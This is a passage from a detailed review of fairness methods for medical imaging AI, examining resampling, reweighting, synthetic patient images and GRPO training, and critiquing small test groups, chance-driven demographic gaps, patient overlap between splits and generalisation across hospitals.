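PadChest has a similar mismatch, since patients over 65 are the largest age group there but never had the highest scores. Resampling widened the age gap and slightly lowered overall quality on all four of the paper's measures. The age gap in GREEN rose from 31.52 to 32.91 points. The information penalty barely helped, with an age gap of 30.53 points and an overall score of 40.03, compared with 39.78 for LLaVA-Rad.

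These results appear to come from one training run per method, and some patient groups are small. The MIMIC-CXR test set has only 51 cases from Hispanic patients and 77 from Asian patients. If GREEN scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across reports, the average for 51 cases has a standard error of 3.5 points. The 7-point increase in the race gap could therefore be partly due to chance.

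Differences in age can also affect the race gap. The race gap in GREEN was wider with the information penalty than with ordinary training, but among patients of the same sex and age bracket it was narrower, at 4.78 points instead of 6.30. The team does not report this comparison for resampling, so the wider race gap seen with resampling might also shrink if patients were matched this way.

In the supervised test, resampling kept far more of the model's quality than reweighting did, but reweighting did better in the GRPO tests by Dai and colleagues. The strength of the weights could explain the difference, since the supervised test used full inverse-frequency weights, which make updates more variable than EQPO's milder weights do.

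### Weak models and equity-scaled scores

Some of the models with the smallest gaps in these tests write poor reports. One method trains a demographic classifier first and then trains the model against it. The resulting model had a race gap of 3.00 points in GREEN and a sex gap of 0.31, but its overall score was 9.36, about a quarter of LLaVA-Rad's.

To keep uniformly weak models from looking fair, *FairLLaVA* ranks methods by an equity-scaled score:

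equity-scaled score = overall score ÷ (1 + gap)

The formula resembles the one Dai and colleagues use, but the gap is expressed in points rather than as a fraction, so a one-point gap halves the score. Qwen2.5-7B, another model with small gaps and weak reports, gets 16.10 ÷ (1 + 1.88) = 5.59 for race. The model trained with the information penalty gets 34.32 ÷ (1 + 9.97) = 3.13, even though its overall score is more than twice as high. With the gaps as fractions, the scores would be 15.8 and 31.2.

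This scaling can also make resampling look successful when the gap changes very little. On PadChest, resampling reduced the sex gap in RadGraph F1 from 0.19 to 0.01 points and lowered the overall score from 15.35 to 14.34, yet the equity-scaled score rose from 12.90 to 14.20. The raw gaps and overall scores are a better guide to the effect of resampling.

The equity-scaled scores are still useful for comparing versions of the same method with similar overall quality. On MIMIC-CXR, balancing race alone gave an equity-scaled GREEN score of 3.40 for race, compared with 2.13 for balancing race, age and sex together. Ordinary training scored higher than either, at 3.97. On HAM10000, resampling lowered the equity-scaled accuracy for sex from 14.12 to 11.83 and raised it for age from 2.02 to 2.19.

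### A smaller gap in glaucoma diagnosis

*Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* reports a much clearer success for reweighting. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B on retinal images from 7,000 patients, training 0.24% of the parameters. They added a layer that classifies each patient as having glaucoma or not, instead of having the model write its diagnosis as text.

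The team gave each ethnic group an inverse-frequency weight (1 ÷ its share of the patients), capped at 10. Without the cap, the weights would be about 23 for Hispanic patients, 19 for patients of unknown ethnicity and 1.1 for everyone else. The cap prevented sudden jumps in the loss when a batch of two contained only minority patients.

Weighting reduced the accuracy gap between ethnic groups from 3.80 to 1.17 points, or by 69%. Overall accuracy changed little, from 53.50% to 53.15%. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct diagnoses:

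| Ethnicity | Test patients | Correct, ordinary LoRA | Correct, weighted LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic | 1,816 | 970 (53.41%) | 965 (53.14%) |
| Hispanic | 76 | 43 (56.58%) | 41 (53.95%) |
| Unknown | 108 | 57 (52.78%) | 57 (52.78%) |

The gap shrank because the model diagnosed two fewer Hispanic patients correctly. No group gained, so this is levelling down. The method also put extra weight on Hispanic patients even though their accuracy was already the highest.

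Even the original gap could easily be due to chance. If a model were 53% accurate for everyone, groups of these sizes would still show an average gap of about 7 points, which is larger than any gap in the ethnicity tests.

Chance could also explain the erratic results of the team's other method, which penalises the accuracy gap during training. The gap was 2.10 points with a weak penalty, 6.04 with a medium one and 2.01 with a strong one. The paper suggests that the medium penalty overcorrected for Hispanic patients, but it reports only one run per setting.

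An accuracy of 53.15% is also close to useless for diagnosis. The data match a collection of 10,000 patients from a Boston eye hospital that *FairCLIP* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) made public. *MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 50.5% of those patients have glaucoma. If the test set has the same balance, a model that diagnosed everyone with glaucoma would be 50.5% accurate, less than three points below the fine-tuned model.

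The cases should also be easier to classify than those in an ordinary clinic. Luo and colleagues defined glaucoma as a loss of more than 3 decibels on a visual field test, along with other abnormal results. Patients without glaucoma had normal results and a loss of no more than 1 decibel. The collection omits patients between those limits, who would be harder to classify.

The paper's untuned baseline was 50.15% accurate, but its added classification layer had random weights, so this figure does not show what Qwen could already do. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, by an overlapping team, reports that the same model was 64.9% accurate without fine-tuning when simply asked for a diagnosis. Adding eight example cases, chosen to balance both the diagnoses and a demographic attribute, raised accuracy to 66.4% and reduced the average accuracy gap from 9.88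 to 5.75 points.

Fine-tuning may not have made Qwen 12 points worse, because the two papers describe different test splits and the models may have been given different text. The collection includes notes in which ophthalmologists summarise the diagnosis, so a model given those notes has a much easier task than one given only the image. Still, the fine-tuned model is too weak to show whether reweighting would help a model that can diagnose glaucoma.

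### Adding synthetic patients

Repeating real images gives a model no new examples of a small group. A generative model can instead create artificial X-rays with a chosen disease, sex, age and race. These images vary more than repeated copies, but the generator can only draw on what it learned from real patients.

In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained such a generator, ChexGen, on about 960,000 X-rays with text descriptions. They then added synthetic images of under-represented groups to MIMIC-CXR until those groups were as large as the majority, and trained an image classifier on the balanced dataset.

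| Attribute | Worst group's F1, before | Worst group's F1, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | .338 | .387 | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Race | .321 | .394 | 2.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Age | .363 | .419 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |

The gaps narrowed while every group's results could improve, unlike in the glaucoma study. Adding the gap to the worst group's F1 gives the best group's F1, which rose from .350 to .406 for race. The best scores by sex and age also rose.

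However, balancing may not be the main reason for these gains. Among the age groups, scores were lowest for patients aged 66 and over, but these patients made up more than 60% of the training data. If Ji and colleagues balanced age separately, they would have added no images of these patients, yet the group's F1 rose from .363 to at least .419. The classifier probably learned about disease from synthetic images of younger patients. In a separate test, adding synthetic images without balancing the groups raised the average AUC for 14 findings from .780 to .801.

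Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, used synthetic images on a larger scale. They used their generator, RoentGen-v2, to turn each report from about 67,000 real X-rays into images for both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Separate classifiers checked whether each image matched the requested demographics. After the team discarded the 9.4% of requests that repeatedly failed, 565,154 images remained. The synthetic set included 97,903 X-rays of Asian patients, compared with 2,452 in the real set.

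Using the same reports for every sex and race gives these groups nearly the same mix of diseases, whereas ordinary resampling can change how common a disease is in the training data. But the requested disease does not always appear clearly in the synthetic image. A standard classifier identified the diseases with an average AUC of .81 in synthetic images, compared with .88 in real ones, so training on the synthetic images may introduce some wrong labels.

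The effect of the synthetic images depended on how the team used them. On MIMIC-CXR, a classifier trained only on real X-rays had an AUC of .772. Mixing in all the synthetic images left it almost unchanged at .770, but training on the synthetic images first and then on the real ones raised it to .798.

This two-stage training also narrowed the gaps in underdiagnosis, or missed disease. Between groups defined by sex and race, the gap fell from 26.0 to 21.0 points, although the intervals overlap (21.3 to 30.7 and 18.0 to 24.1). Between groups defined by sex and age, it fell from 61.4 to 51.9 points. The model ranked patients better overall, but the AUC gap by sex and race stayed at .149.

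Neither team compared its balanced images with oversampled real ones, or with the same number of synthetic images in the original demographic proportions. The second comparison would show how much of the benefit comes from balance and how much from having more images. Both teams trained image classifiers, so their results may not apply to models that answer in text.

### Comparing supervised training with GRPO

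A limited search found no study that tests resampling with both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on the same data. *FairLLaVA* and Dai and colleagues both use HAM10000, and their results show that resampling can have mixed effects with either kind of training. But they use different models, answer formats and measures, so comparing them cannot show whether GRPO makes those effects better or worse.

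Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO should respond differently to cases that a model nearly always gets wrong. In supervised fine-tuning with a one-word answer, the push towards the correct answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives that answer. If p is 1%, the push is close to its maximum. With GRPO, about 90% of draws of such a case would have no effect, because all ten rollouts would be wrong. Extra draws should therefore help more in supervised fine-tuning, though the model may also memorise the cases more easily.

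Because of this difference, the constant predictions in the GRPO tests may also result more from the reward than from resampling. When a model cannot tell diseased patients from healthy ones, GRPO's right-or-wrong reward pushes it to always give the more common diagnosis. If 10% of patients have the disease, supervised training instead pushes it to give each patient a 10% probability of disease. Slight differences between images can still affect these probabilities, and a developer can lower the threshold for a positive answer.

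An experiment could separate the two effects by training one starting model in four ways: supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, each with ordinary and balanced draws. For any measure, such as sensitivity in the worst-served group, the effect of using GRPO on resampling would be

(GRPO balanced − GRPO ordinary) − (supervised balanced − supervised ordinary)

A result near zero would mean that resampling works about equally well with and without reinforcement learning. Each of the four models would need several training runs, because the calculation combines their chance variation. The experiment should also include a small, badly served patient group, since resampling is most likely to help there.

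## How far do the results carry over to other patients and hospitals?

The GRPO tests give little reason to expect the same results with other patients. Some patient groups in the test data include only a few diseased patients, and every test image comes from a collection that also supplied training images. None of the tests involved a new hospital, and research on other medical imaging models suggests that a gap between demographic groups that was narrowed at one hospital can widen again at another.

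### What a small test group can show

If a model finds 10 of 20 diseased patients, its measured sensitivity is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. With 100 diseased patients and the same measured sensitivity, the interval still runs from about 40% to 60%.

Dai and colleagues tested on 225 chest X-ray records, which cover 14 labels, two sexes and four age brackets. A finding present in a tenth of the records would appear in about 22 of them. If those were spread evenly, there would be about 11 for each sex and five or six for each age bracket.

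Averaging over the 14 labels removes some of the noise. If every finding were this common, the model detected 30% of each, and its errors were unrelated, the gap between women and men in average true positive rate would still have a margin of error of about 10 points in either direction. Chance could then explain MedGemma's 5.9-point gap after plain GRPO, and its 12.1-point gap after resampling would be only just outside the margin. The real margin is probably wider, because some findings are rarer and many occur together.

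At about six recordings per patient, the 96 ultrasound recordings come from only about 16 patients, or four per age bracket, before splitting by COVID status.

The 515 brain scan slices come from only about 17 patients, if the test set is made up of whole patients. A standard formula gives the number of independent scans that would provide the same information:

effective number = slices ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

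With 30 slices per patient and a correlation of 0.3 between the model's errors on slices from the same patient, the 515 slices carry about as much information as 53 independent scans.

The mammogram results for the oldest age bracket may come from only three patients. The published accuracies for that bracket are multiples of 1/36, which is what 12 images each judged on three grades would produce, and a standard mammogram has four images.

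The standard deviations that Dai and colleagues report do not show how much the results would vary with different patients, because every training run was tested on the same images. After EQPO, for example, MedGemma gave every mammogram the same grade in each run, so its equal opportunity difference on mammograms was 13.33 ± 0.00 points. The gap could have been very different with another handful of patients over 75 whose mammograms had other grades.

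### Why noise looks like unfairness

The gap between the largest and smallest group values can never be negative, so chance errors in different directions widen it instead of cancelling out. This effect grows with the number of groups.

The table shows the gap that would appear on average if a model had exactly 50% sensitivity in every group.

| Diseased patients per group | 95% interval for one group, if half are found | Average false gap, two groups | Average false gap, four groups |
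|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 13 points | 23 points |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 8 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 6 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 46% to 54% | 3 points | 5 points |

One small group is enough to cause the problem. If three groups have 1,000 diseased patients each and the fourth has 20, the average false gap is still about 10 points.

The noise also depends on how much disease the model detects. With 20 diseased patients in each of four groups, a model with 5% sensitivity in every group would show an average gap of about 9 points by chance, compared with 23 points at 50% sensitivity. A method can therefore seem fairer because it makes the model miss more disease.

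A permutation test would show how much of a gap could be noise. Researchers would shuffle the demographic labels among patients with the same diagnosis, recompute the gap, and repeat this thousands of times. If shuffled labels often gave a gap as large as the real one, the data would provide little evidence of unequal performance. For the brain scans, they would have to shuffle the labels by patient rather than by slice.

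### Age gaps without unequal treatment

Accuracy gaps between age brackets are hard to interpret because older patients have more disease. In the test set's brain scans, about 12% of slices from patients aged 26 to 50 show bleeding, compared with 34% from patients aged 51 to 75. After plain GRPO, Qwen never reported bleeding, so its accuracy was 88.0% in the younger bracket and 66.3% in the older one, a gap of almost 22 points even though it gave the same answer for everyone.

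Qwen's constant predictions produced age gaps in the same way on ISIC-2020 (10 points) and mammograms (21 points). The three collections together account for 5.3 points of its 9.43-point overall accuracy gap. The mammogram gap would be about 8 points if the oldest bracket's average covered five grades instead of three.

Age can also be correlated with how or where staff took the image. Frail patients are more likely to have a chest X-ray in bed, with the beam passing from front to back. Gupta and colleagues found that simple classifiers could identify the view almost perfectly from a chest X-ray model's internal features, and that the model's diagnostic performance varied by view. An age gap on chest X-rays may therefore partly be a gap between bedside and standing images. The mammograms come from two hospitals in Hanoi, and if one sees older patients, the age gap would include any difference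 between the hospitals.

Comparing patients of different ages who have the same disease and were imaged in the same view at the same hospital would separate the effect of age from the effects of disease, view and hospital. Most of the seven collections have test sets too small for this comparison.

### Could one patient be in both training and test data?

When researchers split data for training and testing, they normally keep all of a patient's images in the same part, because otherwise a model can score well by recognising a patient it has already seen. Rafferty and Rajan, for example, split their chest X-rays by patient.

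Dai and colleagues do not say whether they kept each patient's images together when they split the data into training and test sets. This matters most for the brain scans, where 82 patients supplied 2,501 slices. If the team had assigned slices at random, a patient with 30 slices would have had about a 99.9% chance of appearing in both sets.

Judging by the test set sizes, the team probably split the brain scans and ultrasound recordings by patient but not the skin images, though only the code or the patient identifiers could confirm this. In all three skin collections, the test set is exactly a fifth of the images, rounded down. A split by image would give that size, whereas a split by patient would match it only by luck. A fifth of the brain scans would be 500 slices, but the test set has 515, as might happen if the team assigned whole patients to one set. The 96 ultrasound recordings equal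 16 patients with six recordings each.

The split may be older than the fairness experiment. *CLIMB* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 44 public medical datasets by some of the same researchers, used test sets of the same size as the experiment's for ISIC-2020 and PAD-UFES-20.

Splitting PAD-UFES-20 by image would be a serious flaw, because its 2,298 photos show only 1,641 lesions. With a random split, between 29% and 46% of test photos would show a lesion that is also in the training set, depending on how the repeats are distributed. ISIC-2020 has about 16 images per patient, so nearly every test image would share a patient with the training data. This overlap is less serious if the images show different lesions, because recognising the patient does not reveal the diagnosis.

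Overlap between training and test patients would not affect all the methods equally. Resampling makes it easier for a model to memorise the few minority patients, and if they are also in the test set, this looks like better diagnosis in the groups that resampling is meant to help. Qwen's clearest gain from resampling was on PAD-UFES-20, so that result needs checking on new patients. Overlap cannot explain MedGemma's losses on brain scans.

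The test images may also overlap with the model's earlier training data. *QoQ-Med* trained a predecessor of QoQ-Med3-8B on *CLIMB*, which includes at least five of the seven collections. If QoQ-Med3-8B was trained similarly but with a different split, its training data may have included some of the test images. Every method started from the same model, so this would distort the overall scores more than the comparison between methods.

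### Patients and attributes left out

The experiment measured gaps by age and by sex separately. The paper reports no results for combinations such as women over 75. A model can do well on average for women and for older patients but badly for older women.

Dai and colleagues did not compare patients by race, skin tone or income, and their results do not cover children. The omission of skin tone is notable because three of the seven collections consist of skin images. The team acknowledges that its categories may miss some of the ways patients differ, and suggests studying more attributes and their combinations.

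Balancing one attribute does not guarantee smaller gaps in another. In the supervised tests described earlier, resampling narrowed the age and sex gaps in X-ray reports, but the race gap in one score nearly doubled. GRPO with resampling could also widen a race gap, but nobody measured this in the experiment.

The experiment also scored diagnoses against stored labels and did not follow what happened to patients. The chest X-ray labels are themselves doubtful. Two radiologists working with Rafferty and Rajan reviewed 120 CheXpert images, 20 for each of six labels, and each agreed with about half of the labels. For pneumonia, one agreed with 35% and the other with 15%. The sample is small and the radiologists sometimes disagreed with each other, but a model rewarded for matching such labels could do worse when doctors judge its answers.

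### Moving to another hospital

The seven collections come from several countries, including the United States, Vietnam, Brazil, Iraq and the Netherlands, but the study did not test whether the results carry over from one hospital to another. All the ultrasound is from Maastricht and all the brain scans are from one Iraqi hospital, and the model was trained on images from each place before it was tested.

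Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied this question in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024), using classifiers for X-rays and images of skin and eyes. Methods that corrected a model's use of demographic shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but this advantage did not carry over to new settings. The fairest models in new settings were often those that encoded less demographic information. Gupta and colleagues found no such link between the demographic information a model encoded and its gaps, but they used only one dataset, so their results do not show whether this holds across hospitals.

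The heart-scan study by Lee and colleagues cannot settle the question, because there was little bias to correct at its outside hospital.

The smallest group differs between hospitals, which is one reason a correction may not carry over. Rafferty and Rajan trained the image classifier DenseNet-161 separately on three collections that record age and sex, and tested each version on other patients from the same collection.

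| Collection | Women, share of patients | AUC, women | AUC, men | Over 65, share of patients | AUC, ages 40 to 64 | AUC, over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (California) | 34.4% | .798 | .853 | 32.3% | .883 | .746 |
| ChestX-ray14 (Maryland) | 45.4% | .901 | .933 | 11.9% | .938 | .612 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 52.9% | .913 | .958 | 62.6% | .966 | .824 |

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that performance follows each group's share of the data. PadChest does not fit that explanation, because women and patients over 65 are each in the majority there and still have lower scores. Sampling groups equally would give women more weight in California and slightly less in Spain, although the model performs worse for them in both places. It would also cut the over-65s' share in PadChest from 63% to a third. A developer would do better to base sampling shares on measured performance at each hospital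 than to copy a rule based on group size.

The model can also perform much worse on data from other hospitals. DenseNet-161 trained on CheXpert had an AUC of .848 on CheXpert, .766 on PadChest and .561 on MIMIC, where .5 is chance. The drop on MIMIC is surprisingly large because the same software produced the labels for both CheXpert and MIMIC, so a technical mismatch in the images may have contributed. Seven networks trained on CheXpert had AUCs ranging from .543 to .880 on PadChest, which does not fit well with the paper's conclusion that the choice of network matters less than the pair of hospitals.

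A change of hospital can even make a useless model look fair. Rafferty and Rajan set each model's thresholds at its home hospital and used the same thresholds at other hospitals. One network trained on ChestX-ray14 had 99.9% sensitivity and 0.1% specificity on MIMIC, so it reported disease in almost everyone. With sensitivity that high, the sensitivity gap between large patient groups must be close to zero.

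Training on many sources may help a model adapt to new tasks. In *CLIMB*, models pre-trained on the broad collection learned new tasks from up to 32 labelled examples and did up to 29% better on ultrasound than models pre-trained on existing datasets. But better overall performance does not necessarily narrow the gaps between patient groups.

The existing data would allow a first test of whether fairness carries over. HAM10000 and PAD-UFES-20 use the same five diagnoses, but HAM10000 has images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, while PAD-UFES-20 has smartphone photos from a Brazilian university. Researchers could leave PAD-UFES-20 out of training, run plain GRPO and GRPO+RS on the other collections, and compare the demographic gaps on all 2,298 photos. This would give five times as many test images as before and rule out overlap between training and test data within PAD-UFES-20.

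### The developers' own limits and the released models

Dai and colleagues describe their models as research prototypes and warn against clinical use without regulatory approval and clinical validation. They write that fairness measures like theirs are necessary but not sufficient, and that a deployed system would also need tests of treatment recommendations, time to diagnosis and patient-reported outcomes. They have not tried the method on health records, genetic data or signals recorded over time. They do not list the small test groups or possible patient overlap among their limitations.

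The team has released two models trained with EQPO, EquiMedGemma-4B and EquiQoQ-Med3-8B, along with the training and evaluation code. Hospitals can therefore test these models on their own patients without repeating the training. Skin cancer would be a sensible place to start, because the MedGemma version classified every lesion in the ISIC-2020 test set as benign. Neither of these models was trained with GRPO+RS, so anyone who wants to test resampling at another hospital would need to train a model first.
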